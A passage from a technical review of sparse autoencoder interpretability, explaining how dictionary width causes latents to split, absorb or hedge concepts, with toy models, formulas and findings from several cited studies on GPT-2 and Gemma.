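Not all the extra latents in a wider dictionary come from splitting. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake latents near the San Francisco latents in their dictionaries of 4 million and 34 million latents. Their dictionary of 1 million has no similar latents, even among those closest in direction to the earthquake group.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" examined what decides whether a concept has a latent, using between 100 and 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. The model was given a phrase naming each concept, and the five latents most active on the last token were selected. Claude 3 Sonnet then explained what each latent responds to, and a human rater judged whether any explanation specifically picked out the concept. The paper also counted how often each concept's name occurs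 in text like that used for training.

Common concepts almost always had a latent, and rare ones did not. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance was slightly below one over the number of live latents:

$$f_{50} \lesssim \frac{1}{M_{\text{live}}} .$$

The dictionary of 1 million latents has almost no dead ones, so its threshold is a little under one mention per million tokens. About 35 percent of the latents in the dictionary of 4 million are dead, which leaves 2.7 million and a threshold of about one mention in 2.7 million tokens. The dictionary of 34 million has about 12 million live latents. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. They conclude that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. If each concept has to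 appear a fixed number of times in training, the amount of training data has to grow in proportion.

Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept's frequency matters in the autoencoder's training text or in the language model's, because the two are very similar. Counting names is also a rough measure of frequency, since a search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal. All the concepts in the test are things with one-word names, and it is not obvious how to count occurrences of sentiment or harmfulness.

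Still, the rule suggests that rarity is not the problem for a concept as common as positive sentiment. Even in a dictionary of 16,384 latents, the threshold would be around one occurrence in 16,000 tokens. The rule matters more for specific concepts. A particular nerve agent mentioned once in 10 million tokens would need a dictionary with about 10 million live latents, and at that width a broad concept such as chemical weapons has probably split many times. The same dictionary can be too wide for one concept and too narrow for another. In the 34-million-latent dictionary, San Francisco has eleven latents, but Templeton and colleagues could find latents for only about 60 percent of London's boroughs, although the model can list them all when asked.

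A reconstruction can preserve information about a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A probe on those two latents would detect the city even though a search for the single best latent would fail.

### Tracing latents from one width to another

The base64 and San Francisco families are hand-picked examples. Measuring how much of a wider dictionary consists of split latents requires a rule that applies to every latent. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) paired each latent in a larger dictionary with the latent in a smaller one whose decoder direction was closest. Their autoencoders reconstructed text embeddings, single vectors that each summarise a whole text, rather than a language model's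 internal activations. The texts were about 425,000 abstracts of astronomy and computer science papers.

Some latents appeared in dictionaries of several sizes with nearly the same direction, activity and meaning. Others were active on only some of the documents that activated their nearest neighbour in the smaller dictionary, and a few had almost nothing in common with it. Nearest neighbours became less similar as the dictionaries grew and as more latents were active at once.

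O'Neill and colleagues also looked for broad and narrow latents inside a single dictionary. They linked latents that are often active on the same abstracts, with each link running from the more frequently active latent to the less frequent one. This produced groups with one broad parent and several narrower children. In the astronomy dictionaries, a child was typically active together with its parent about 7 to 12 times as often as with another child. In the computer science dictionaries, the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5. At least in the astronomy dictionaries, a broad latent can therefore stay active alongside its more specific versions, so the appearance of narrow latents does not prove that the broad one has gone. However, the search included only latents that a language model could describe accurately, and clean groups covered 23 to 41 percent of latents, depending on the dictionary.

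### Stitching two dictionaries together

Similar directions do not show whether a latent in the wider dictionary carries any information that the narrower one lacks. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving latents from one dictionary into another, a method they call stitching. It relies on the fact that a reconstruction is a sum, so one can add terms to it or take terms away. If $S$ is the set of latents kept from the smaller dictionary and $T$ the set taken from the larger one, the combined reconstruction is

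$$\hat{x} = \alpha\, b_S + (1-\alpha)\, b_T + \sum_{i \in S} z_i\, d_i + \sum_{j \in T} z_j\, d_j, \qquad \alpha = \frac{|S|}{|S|+|T|}.$$

Each latent keeps its own encoder, so it is active on the same tokens as before. The weight $\alpha$ mixes the bias vectors of the two decoders, but these vectors are nearly identical in the GPT-2 dictionaries, and exchanging them makes almost no difference.

The procedure has four steps:

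1. For each latent in the larger dictionary, find the highest cosine between its decoder direction and any decoder direction in the smaller one. If this is below a threshold, the latent counts as novel. Otherwise it counts as a reconstruction latent, meaning that it restates something the smaller dictionary already has.
2. Add the novel latents to the smaller dictionary one at a time. More latents are now active on each token, and the reconstruction error falls.
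3. Draw a link between a latent in the smaller dictionary and one in the larger dictionary whenever their cosine is above the threshold. The links sort the latents into connected groups.
4. For each group, take out the latents from the smaller dictionary and put in those from the larger one. This usually lowers the number of active latents. Once all the groups have changed places, the result is the larger dictionary.

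Step 2 has to leave out the reconstruction latents because adding them would duplicate information. If the small dictionary already has a latent for "with", adding the larger dictionary's latent for "with" gives the reconstruction about twice as much of that direction as it should have.

In a forum post that preceded the paper, Bussmann and Leask compared the two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries, which have 768 and 1,536 latents. With a threshold of 0.7, 657 latents in the larger dictionary are novel and 879 are reconstruction latents. They then added each latent from the larger dictionary to the smaller one on its own and recorded whether the error went up or down.

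| Type of latent | Lowers the error | Raises the error |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (657) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (879) | 281 | 598 |

Adding all 657 novel latents lowered the error by almost 10 percent. One of them is active on "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary respond to words such as "suggest" and "note", "surely" and "no doubt", and "protect" and "security", with cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.35. Where this latent is active, the smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger dictionary's is only 0.29 higher. A latent for "with" is practically the same in both dictionaries, with a cosine similarity of 0.99.

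Separate training runs never agree completely, so judging these counts requires comparing two dictionaries of equal width. Leask and colleagues found that 94 percent of latents had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7 in another GPT-2 dictionary of the same width. Between dictionaries of widths 768 and 1,536, the share was only 57 percent. The change in width therefore accounts for most of the unmatched latents, although the larger dictionary also has a slightly higher L0.

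The cosine threshold of 0.7 is less secure. Bussmann and Leask call it somewhat arbitrary, and a third of the latents above it still lowered the error. For two dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, Leask and colleagues had to use 0.4 to get a similar division. The choice also affects which latents count as combinations of others. A direction halfway between two perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it barely passes. An equal mixture of three perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.58 with each, so it counts as novel even though the smaller dictionary may have a latent for every part of it.

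Some connected groups consist of one latent in the smaller dictionary and two in the larger, which is ordinary splitting. In others, one latent in the larger dictionary is linked to several in the smaller, as in the graph of mathematics and physics latents. Most exchanges in step 4 raise the reconstruction error somewhat when made alone, but they nearly always reduce the number of active latents. This suggests that splitting mainly makes the code sparser, while novel latents mainly make the reconstruction more accurate.

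Bussmann and Leask also built dictionaries by collecting novel latents from dictionaries of successive widths and retraining the decoder. One such dictionary, with 40,214 latents, reconstructed activations better than an ordinary one with 98,304. The comparison is uneven, though, because the collected dictionaries have many more latents active at once. At a width of about 10,000, their L0 is 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary dictionary of 12,288. The result therefore doesn't establish that more than half of the wider dictionary only restates what narrower ones contain.

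### Taking latents apart with a second autoencoder

If some latents in a wide dictionary are combinations, it should be possible to break them down. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. Its inputs are not activation vectors but the 49,152 decoder directions of a wide GPT-2 dictionary. It approximates each of them as

$$d_i \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{2304} a_{ij}\, m_j ,$$

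where the $m_j$ are the directions of 2,304 meta-latents and on average only four of the weights $a_{ij}$ are above zero for any one latent.

The latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words that begin with a capital E. A latent for rugby combines sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words that begin with R. One for the Android operating system combines mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities. The directions evidently hold information about spelling as well as meaning.

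Leask and colleagues tested the meta-latent descriptions on a random sample of 1,000 latents. For each latent, they showed GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of its meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent from five options. It chose correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

The meta-latents explain 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions. By the formula for chance cosines, the best four of 2,304 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would explain at most about 8 percent. A dictionary trained on random input would explain more than that, but probably not 55 percent, so the directions of the wide dictionary do share components. The remaining 45 percent is still a lot, and some of it may be what distinguishes Einstein from any other famous German scientist.

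Many meta-latents also have a close counterpart in an ordinary narrow dictionary, the 3,072-latent GPT-2 dictionary that Leask and colleagues trained on activation vectors. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with its nearest counterpart and retrained only the encoder, the approximation became only slightly worse. So the latents of a wide dictionary are roughly sums of a few latents from a narrow one.

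### Matched latents with different peaks

These comparisons match latents by decoder direction, which doesn't show where in a text the matched latents are most active. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, compared six dictionaries from Gemma Scope, Google's collection for its Gemma 2 models. The six cover one layer at three widths and two levels of sparsity. Noël paired latents from two dictionaries if each was the other's nearest neighbour, then checked whether both were most active on the same token of a test text.

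Between 30 and 48 percent of the matched latents agreed, depending on the two dictionaries. Agreement rose with cosine similarity, from about 10 percent for pairs between 0.5 and 0.6 to at most 60 percent for pairs above 0.9. Some of the dictionaries also differ in sparsity, so the result does not isolate the effect of width.

The 30 to 48 percent agreement on the highest-activation token in Noël's comparison does not contradict Leask and colleagues' finding that, above a cosine of 0.5, decoder similarity predicts activation similarity well. The top token is very sensitive to small differences. If a latent's two highest activations are 10.1 and 10.0, a tiny change in the encoder is enough to swap them. The agreement is also far above chance, since the latents were typically active at about 100 positions in the test text. In a separate set of dictionaries, Noël found that agreement falls as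 the test text gets longer, because a longer text has more candidates for the top position.

A shift in where a latent peaks has little effect on F1 and AUROC, which count all the examples. It matters more for causal tests, which often remove a latent only at the token where it is most active. A latent's effect may then appear to differ between two dictionaries because the experimenter measured it at different tokens. Similarly, two people reading top examples at two widths could describe nearly the same latent differently because they saw different texts, and mistake this for a sign of splitting.

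Noël also cites an experiment by Paulo and Belrose in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different random seeds shared only about 30 percent of their latents. Leask and colleagues report 94 percent for autoencoders of equal width in GPT-2, but the two studies used different models, training methods and criteria for a match. Noël notes that TopK autoencoders depend more on the seed than ReLU autoencoders, which Leask and colleagues used, so comparing widths with one seed each is riskier for TopK.

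### True features or combinations

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of features that a dictionary of unlimited size would recover. Many of these features form groups with similar directions because they lead to similar predictions. For example, several features for a full stop in different contexts would all raise the probability of a space followed by a capital letter. A dictionary with too few latents has one less specific latent that roughly covers the whole group. On this view, the specific latents in a larger dictionary are the model's real features, and a smaller dictionary describes the same features more coarsely, so the exact size would not matter very much.

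Leask and colleagues argue instead that split latents can be composites of the model's real features, which are simpler. Suppose those features are three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each, so a blue square activates two. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for every combination, so a blue square activates only one. The wider dictionary has no new information, but the sparsity penalty favours it because its code is sparser, even when colour and shape are independent.

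The similarity of directions within a family fits both accounts. Suppose every latent in the family is a composite of a shared direction $g$ and an equally large specific part, with all these parts perpendicular to one another. Any two members then have a cosine of 0.5, and each has a cosine of 0.71 with $g$. In the earlier example, the concept direction was the average of eleven true features with a pairwise cosine of 0.5, and each feature's cosine with it was 0.74, which no realistic measurement could distinguish from 0.71.

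Latents with several parents are better evidence for composites. A latent for "blue square" should resemble the latents for both "blue" and "square", and Leask and colleagues found this pattern for some reconstruction latents. The change Bricken and colleagues describe, from separate token and context latents to latents for a token in a context, looks very much like combining colours and shapes into coloured shapes. But their dictionaries decompose a layer whose neurons can compute combinations, so the model may really have a separate feature for "the" in algebra. Leask and colleagues worked on the residual stream, so both accounts could be right about different parts of a model.

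The base64 family doesn't settle whether splitting divides a concept or combines independent ones either. The digit latent could easily be a combination of "base64" and "digit", since digits occur in all kinds of text. The ASCII latent looks more like a real subdivision of base64, because base64-encoded ASCII text occurs only inside base64.

A commenter on Bussmann and Leask's post suggested checking how often the members of a family are active together. If they rarely are, they are alternatives, like different kinds of one thing. If they usually appear in mixtures, they together describe a range of values, as red, green and blue do for colour. The children in O'Neill and colleagues' astronomy groups are rarely active together, so they look like alternatives. This check would help describe a family, but it would not show whether the model stores the simpler parts, because composites such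 as "blue square" and "red circle" also exclude each other.

The two accounts have different implications for finding a single harmfulness latent. If the narrow latents are the model's true features, the model may have no single harmfulness feature, and a broad latent exists only while the dictionary is too small to replace it. If the narrow latents are composites, the model does have the broad feature, and a large dictionary could in principle keep a latent for it. But whenever a composite such as "harmful request about chemistry" is active, it already adds the harmful direction to the reconstruction, and activating the broad latent as well would make the code less sparse.

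## Why training merges concepts in narrow dictionaries and splits them in wide ones

Training lowers the sum of the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty, and neither term depends on whether a latent matches a concept a person would name. In a narrow dictionary, the error is lowest when one latent covers several related concepts. In a wide dictionary, the sum is often lowest when each specific case of a concept has its own latent.

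### A parent with n children

Let $a$ be the direction of a parent concept such as "dog", and let $b_1, \dots, b_n$ be the directions of $n$ child concepts, such as breeds. All these directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Whenever a text mentions a dog, the activation vector is $a + b_i$, and each breed is equally likely. Inputs without a dog have no component along any of these directions. The difference of means for "dog" is then

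$$\Delta\mu = a + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i .$$

By symmetry, a logistic probe fitted to these inputs points the same way.

If the dictionary has room for only one dog latent, the best direction for it is $\Delta\mu$. It gives the same reconstruction for every breed, and the squared error is

$$\lVert (a+b_i) - \Delta\mu \rVert^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

A dictionary with $n$ latents, one along each vector $a + b_i$, reconstructs every input without error using one active latent. A dictionary with one latent for $a$ and one for each $b_i$ also has no error, but it needs $n+1$ latents and uses two on each input.

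| Dictionary | Latents | Active per input | Squared error | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family latent | 1 | 1 | $1 - 1/n$ | $\sqrt{1 + 1/n}$ |
| Split latents | $n$ | 1 | 0 | $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ |
| Parent latent and child latents | $n+1$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The split latents have a lower penalty than the separate parent and child latents, whether the penalty counts active latents (1 versus 2) or adds up their activations (1.41 versus 2). A TopK autoencoder has no penalty, but splitting frees one of its $k$ active latents to represent something else on the same token. In the earlier example of colours and shapes, the composites needed more latents than the parts, but in a hierarchy they need one fewer because each child has only one parent. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of latents for "punctuation mark and comma" and "punctuation mark and question" in a dictionary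 with no latent for punctuation marks in general.

At widths in between, each latent covers a group of breeds. If $m$ latents cover the $n$ breeds, the average squared error is $1 - m/n$, however the breeds are divided among them. Each additional latent therefore lowers the average error on dog inputs by $1/n$, and the average error over all text by the frequency of a single breed.

This suggests that training can split a common concept before it gives a rare one its first latent. Suppose dogs appear on one token in 100 and there are ten equally common breeds, so splitting off one breed lowers the error by 0.001. If an unrelated concept has an activation vector of the same length, its first latent lowers the error by twice the concept's frequency, or 0.0002 if it occurs once in 10,000 tokens. Training can therefore lower the error more by splitting "dog" completely than by adding a latent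 for the rare concept. This may also explain why Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had eleven latents for San Francisco and none for many London boroughs.

### The match after a split

A latent that covers $g$ of the $n$ breeds points along $a$ plus the average of those $g$ child directions. It has perfect precision for "dog" and a recall of $g/n$, so

$$\cos(\Delta\mu, d) = \sqrt{\frac{1 + 1/n}{1 + 1/g}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2g}{n+g}.$$

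For ten breeds divided equally, the values are:

| Latents for the family | Breeds per latent | Squared error | Cosine | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.18 |

When the split is complete, any two of the latents have a cosine of 0.5, the value assumed earlier for the San Francisco family. The best cosine with $\Delta\mu$ is $\sqrt{(n+1)/(2n)}$, where $n$ is the number of children. As $n$ grows, F1 approaches zero, but this cosine falls only to about 0.71 because every split latent still contains the whole parent direction. If the parent's component were twice as long as the child's, two split latents would have a cosine of 0.8. With ten children, the best cosine with $\Delta\mu$ would then be 0.91, while F1 would remain 0.18.

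An uneven division lowers the best match much less than an equal one. With two latents for ten breeds, one may cover a single common breed and the other the remaining nine. The error is the same as for an equal division, but the broader latent has a cosine of 0.995 and an F1 of 0.95. A single-latent search would barely show that the family had split, yet a monitor built on the broader latent would miss every mention of the breed it excludes.

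The cosine can also rank two dictionaries in the wrong order. A latent along $a$ alone is active on every dog and has an F1 of 1, but its cosine with $\Delta\mu$ is only $\sqrt{n/(n+1)}$, because $\Delta\mu$ also has a component along each breed's direction. With ten breeds, this cosine is 0.95, well above that of the split latents. With two breeds, it is 0.82, below the 0.87 of each split latent. A researcher comparing the dictionaries by cosine would then choose the split one, even though its best latent misses half of all dogs.

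### Conditions that favour a separate parent latent

So far every dog input contained the parent and the child in the same proportion, so all inputs for one breed lay along a single line. If the input is instead $s\,a + t\,b_i$, with the strengths $s$ and $t$ drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 2, the best reconstruction from a latent along $a + b_i$ has an average squared error of 1/3, which is the variance of $s$. Separate latents for $a$ and $b_i$ still have no error.

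If the penalty is $\lambda$ for each active latent, the loss per input is now $1/3 + \lambda$ with the split latents and $2\lambda$ with the separate ones. Separate latents therefore give a lower loss whenever $\lambda$ is below 1/3. In a TopK autoencoder, they are better unless using the second active latent for something else would lower the error by more than 1/3. Sentiment may resemble this case more than dog breeds do, since knowing that a positive review is about a film doesn't tell you whether it is mildly or extremely positive.

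A still wider dictionary can remove this advantage if it has several composites for each breed, with different proportions of parent and child. With three composites, at 15, 45 and 75 degrees from $a$, the average error with one latent active falls to about 0.06, so separate latents give a lower loss only if $\lambda$ is below 0.06. Independent variation therefore preserves the parent latent over a range of widths that depends on the penalty.

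A broad latent can also win when several children are present at once. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider an input with $k$ active children, each consisting of a shared direction and a perpendicular part of length $\alpha$. Using $k$ child latents costs $k\lambda$ and leaves no error. A single latent along the shared direction costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$, so it is cheaper once

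$$\lambda \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With one child per input, the threshold is infinite, which agrees with the example above, where a broad latent never beats the split ones if there is room for all of them. With two children, it is $2\alpha^2$. Zhang and colleagues call the broad outcome "absorption", although most other work uses that word for gaps in a broad latent. When they trained TopK autoencoders on artificial data of this kind, the switch came within one step of the predicted sparsity level in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the dictionaries contained both a parent latent and child latents, a mixture that the formula doesn't cover.

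### Why strict hierarchies are unstable

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that any dictionary must satisfy at a minimum of training with an L1 penalty. One condition rules out a latent that is active only when another latent is active, unless the two have the same direction. A "labrador" latent and a "dog" latent that is active on every dog are such a pair, so they cannot coexist at a minimum.

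The reason is visible in the example. Start with separate latents for $a$ and $b_i$, and tilt the child's decoder direction slightly towards the parent, from $b_i$ to $b_i + \varepsilon a$ (rescaled to length 1). The child latent now supplies a little of the parent direction, so the parent latent's activation can fall from 1 to $1 - \varepsilon$ on that breed. The reconstruction remains exact, and the sum of the activations becomes

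$$(1 - \varepsilon) + \sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2},$$

which decreases steadily from 2 at $\varepsilon = 0$ to 1.41 at $\varepsilon = 1$. Training can follow this slope all the way from separate latents to split ones. At the end the child latent points along $a + b_i$, and the parent latent is inactive on that breed.

If every dog belongs to a breed with its own latent, the parent latent is no longer needed and dies. If some dogs have no breed, or a breed too rare for its own latent, the parent latent stays active only on those dogs. Dorrell therefore treats feature absorption as a form of splitting. In absorption, a broad latent is inactive on some of its own cases because a specific latent carries the broad direction there.

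The parent latent's activation cannot go below zero, so the slope stops early if the parent is sometimes very weak while the child is strong. Independent strengths therefore protect the parent latent. Under Dorrell's conditions, two latents are safe whenever each covers its full range while the other is off. Mutually exclusive categories such as "mammal" and "fish" also meet these conditions if at most half of all tokens mention an animal.

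The argument depends on the L1 penalty. If the penalty instead counts active latents, a small tilt doesn't lower it until the parent's activation reaches zero. There is then no gradient to follow, so separate latents may persist longer in training even though the split dictionary has a lower total loss. The theory also assumes the best possible activations for each input, which a one-layer encoder only approximates, and its conditions are necessary for a minimum but not sufficient.

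Dorrell tested the condition on a ReLU autoencoder for GPT-2. None of about 14 million pairs of its latents violated the condition on the kind of web text used in training, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For instance, a latent for French loan words was active on so much of the French text that it was active every time a latent for "as" and "like" was. A broad latent can thus appear to cover another one completely on a specialised collection of text when it doesn't do so in general, which could make an F1 computed on a narrow labelled data set misleading.

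In the example, the model has a real "dog" direction, but training still removes the dog latent. The absence of a broad latent from a wide dictionary is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the broad feature. O'Neill and colleagues found parent and child latents active together in embeddings of astronomy abstracts. This is consistent with the theory, which rules out only children that are never active without the parent.

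### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

The single dog latent in the example contains a share of every breed. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that this mixing, which it calls feature hedging, happens with correlated concepts in general. It occurs when a dictionary has a latent for one concept but no room for a second concept that tends to occur with the first. The squared error is lower if the latent reconstructs both imperfectly than if it reconstructs one perfectly and ignores the other.

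The simplest experiments use two perpendicular features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and an autoencoder with a single latent. In all of them, $f_1$ is present on a quarter of the inputs.

| Relation | Chance of $f_2$ with $f_1$ | Chance of $f_2$ without $f_1$ | What the latent learns | Does a stronger L1 penalty prevent mixing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | $f_1$ | No mixing to prevent |
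| $f_2$ implies $f_1$ | 0.2 | 0 | $f_1$ plus about a quarter of $f_2$ | No |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | $f_1$ plus some $f_2$ | Yes, if strong enough |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | $f_1$ minus some $f_2$ | No |

The L1 penalty counteracts mixing only when the features are positively correlated but not hierarchical. In that case, a latent that contains some $f_2$ is also active when $f_2$ occurs alone, which increases the penalty. In a hierarchy, $f_2$ never occurs alone. When the features are negatively correlated, the latent's $f_2$ component is negative and only makes the latent less active. With a second latent, the autoencoder recovered both features exactly in the positively and negatively correlated cases, so the mixing there came from having too few latents. But in a hierarchy, a second latent leads to splitting or absorption.

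How much the latent mixes the two features depends on how often they occur together. Chanin and colleagues computed the loss for a parent $f_1$ that is present alone on 10 percent of inputs and together with its child $f_2$ on 30 percent. Minimising the squared error gives a latent along $f_1 + 0.85 f_2$. This latent is active exactly when $f_1$ is present, so its F1 score is 1, but its cosine with $f_1$ is only 0.76. If the two probabilities are swapped, the latent lies along $f_1 + 0.30 f_2$ and the cosine is 0.96.

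The case with the more frequent child also shows how cosine and F1 can favour different widths. A dictionary with two latents would have one for $f_1$ alone and one for $f_1 + f_2$:

| Dictionary | Latent | Cosine with $f_1$ | F1 for $f_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent | $f_1 + 0.85 f_2$ | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Two latents | $f_1$ | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Two latents | $f_1 + f_2$ | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The wider dictionary has the better match by cosine similarity, but the narrower one has the better match by F1. Within the wider dictionary, the latent with the highest cosine similarity is also different from the one with the highest F1.

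This comparison takes $f_1$ itself as the concept direction. If the labelled examples have the same mixture as the training text, three quarters of the positive ones contain $f_2$, and the difference of means is $f_1 + 0.75 f_2$. The hedged latent has a cosine of 0.998 with that direction. The cosine therefore barely reveals hedging unless the researcher has balanced the examples to remove the correlations found in the training text. With balanced examples, the low cosine reflects a real problem with the latent, because steering with it would also add $f_2$.

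The true features of language models are unknown, so to look for hedging in them, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training. For comparison, they trained a copy without the extra latents on the same text. If an old latent had partly represented a concept that now has its own latent, its decoder direction should lose a component along the new one. To compute their hedging score, they project the change in each old decoder direction onto the space spanned by the new ones, average the sizes of these projections, and subtract the corresponding value for random directions. Absorption should not affect the score, because adding a child latent in this way changes the parent's encoder but not its decoder direction.

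On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, the score was much higher at widths of 4,096 and below, and it did not reach zero even at the largest width. Varying L0 from about 5 to 200 had a smaller effect, although BatchTopK autoencoders, which set the number of active latents per batch instead of per token, showed more hedging when L0 was very low. They also showed more hedging than autoencoders with an L1 penalty, which fits the toy model's result for positive correlations.

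The claim that narrower dictionaries hedge more is well supported in the toy models, but the size of the effect in Gemma is hard to judge. Adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by half and one of 65,536 by only 0.1%. The score averages over all the old latents, and 64 new concepts can be closely related to only a limited number of them. The score would therefore probably fall somewhat with width even if the affected latents were as badly mixed in wide dictionaries as in narrow ones. The experiment also did not compare any latent with a labelled concept direction.

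When Chanin and colleagues added one latent to a dictionary of 8,192, the new latent came to respond to stylesheet links in web pages. The old latent that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction responds to "rel", an HTML attribute that most often introduces a stylesheet link but has other uses. Before the addition, the old latent apparently represented the attribute mixed with part of the stylesheet-link concept.

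Shi and colleagues point out that a merged latent is not always an error, because language models may merge correlated features too. If the model stores "rel" and stylesheets along overlapping directions, a latent that combines them describes the model correctly. In the toy models, researchers can tell whether a merged latent is an error only because the designers chose the true features.

### Concepts that fill more than one dimension

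The example also assumed that each child has one direction. Some concepts vary continuously or in a cycle, and models appear to represent them in several dimensions. In the language model Mistral-7B, the average activation vectors for the twelve months form a ring, and moving an activation around the ring changes which month the model predicts. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) gives two reasons why such a concept splits even though it has no parent and child parts.

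One reason is geometric. Suppose the concept's values lie at distance $t$ from the origin in a space of $q$ dimensions, and an autoencoder may use at most $k$ latents for the concept on each input. If $k$ is at least $q$, then $q$ directions reconstruct every value exactly. If $k$ is smaller, the number of latents $N$ needed to keep the error below $\epsilon$ is at least

$$N \;\ge\; C\left(\frac{t}{\epsilon}\right)^{(q-k)/k},$$

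where $C$ doesn't depend on $\epsilon$. The count grows exponentially with the dimension $q$. With one active latent, halving the error in two dimensions doubles the bound, while in six dimensions it multiplies the bound by 32.

Suppose, for example, that a sparse autoencoder has to reconstruct points on a circle in two dimensions. If only one latent can be active at a time and activations are never negative, it needs 32 latents evenly spaced around the circle to keep the error below 10 percent of the radius, and 315 to keep it below 1 percent. If two latents can be active at once, three latents at 120 degrees to one another can reconstruct every point exactly.

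The bound assumes that the concept takes every value in some patch of the sphere. The months do not, since there are only twelve, and twelve latents could represent their average positions exactly. The bound applies better to properties such as colour or temperature, but only in the dimensions they actually fill. A thin curve that winds through six dimensions needs fewer latents than a concept that fills all six.

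Experiments on artificial data are consistent with the geometric argument. Dalili and Mahdavi trained TopK autoencoders on concepts of known dimension and counted how many latents made up 90 percent of the contribution to one concept. When they lowered the total number of active latents from 64 to 32, the count rose from 31.8 to 646.8 for 16-dimensional concepts but stayed near 8 for 4-dimensional concepts.

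The other reason is the L1 penalty, which applies even when enough latents can be active. An input of length $t$ halfway between two perpendicular latents needs an activation of $0.71t$ on each, or $1.41t$ in total. A single latent in the input's direction needs an activation of only $t$, so the penalty is smaller. For the same reason, one latent for $a + b_i$ incurs a smaller penalty than separate latents for $a$ and $b_i$. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for values spread evenly over the sphere and a penalty that isn't too strong, adding any other direction in the concept's space to a perpendicular basis lowers the total loss. The proof assumes ideal activations and doesn't extend to TopK.

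Dorrell extends the L1 argument to show that a sufficiently wide dictionary has an optimal solution with one latent for every ray from the decoder bias through data. Inputs along the same ray can share a latent, and those very close to the bias need none. If activation vectors vary continuously, the number of rays has no natural limit, so splitting continues as long as the dictionary grows. The theory gives no reason to expect a lost parent latent to return at larger widths, which experiments can test.

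Splitting can happen even when a concept isn't multidimensional in the usual sense. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, with one true feature per cloud. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a dictionary of 1,000 random latents had a lower combined error and penalty than the best dictionary with two latents. The objective thus rewarded extra directions that fit the scatter within each cloud.

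Latents on a ring match a concept much as a family of child latents does. Suppose every month is the sum of a shared direction $a$ and a perpendicular vector on a circle, both of length 1. The vectors on the circle average to zero, so the difference of means for "a month is mentioned" is $a$. Each latent on the ring has a cosine of 0.71 with $a$, however many latents there are. If the latents share the cases equally, each one's F1 falls from 0.15 with twelve latents to less than 0.01 with 300. If the ring were centred on the average of the texts without months, the difference of means would be zero, leaving no direction to match.

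### Subspace-aware autoencoders

Dalili and Mahdavi propose replacing single latents with groups. In their subspace-aware autoencoder, the encoder computes a vector for each group, keeps the groups with the largest vectors active, and sets the rest to zero. Using several directions inside an active group adds no sparsity penalty, so the incentive to split that L1 creates disappears. A separate penalty on the sum of the singular values of the product of the group's encoder and decoder matrices keeps the group from using more dimensions than necessary. For a single concept whose values are spread evenly over a sphere, they prove that at the minimum of the objective, one group handles almost every input and spans exactly the concept's space. They have no such proof for inputs with several concepts at once.

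An experiment on GPT-2 compared 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active per token, to ordinary dictionaries of 24,576 latents with the same target of 120 active numbers per token. The test covered ten families of concepts, including weekdays, months, countries and colours. For each family, the activations of the group that best detected it, or of up to six ordinary latents, were used to predict which member the text mentioned. Accuracy was 86.2 percent with the groups and 68.9 percent with the best ordinary dictionary. Family absorption, a measure of how much of a concept's representation its main units miss, was 23.9 percent with the groups and 46.4 percent with the best ordinary dictionary.

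The absorption score counts a whole group as one unit and compares it with single latents, so some of the improvement may come from giving each unit six directions. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the group size to two, family absorption rose to 43.4 percent, nearly the level of ordinary latents. The grouped dictionary also preserved less of the model's prediction performance when its reconstructions replaced the activations (98.7 percent, compared with 99.6 to 99.7 percent for the ordinary dictionaries), and written descriptions predicted a group's activity less accurately than a single latent's.

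Groups can also be too broad. One group in the GPT-2 dictionary is active on days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions of its six dimensions. The group's overall activity would detect time words well but would be poor at picking out months, so finding months requires a classifier on the values along all six dimensions.

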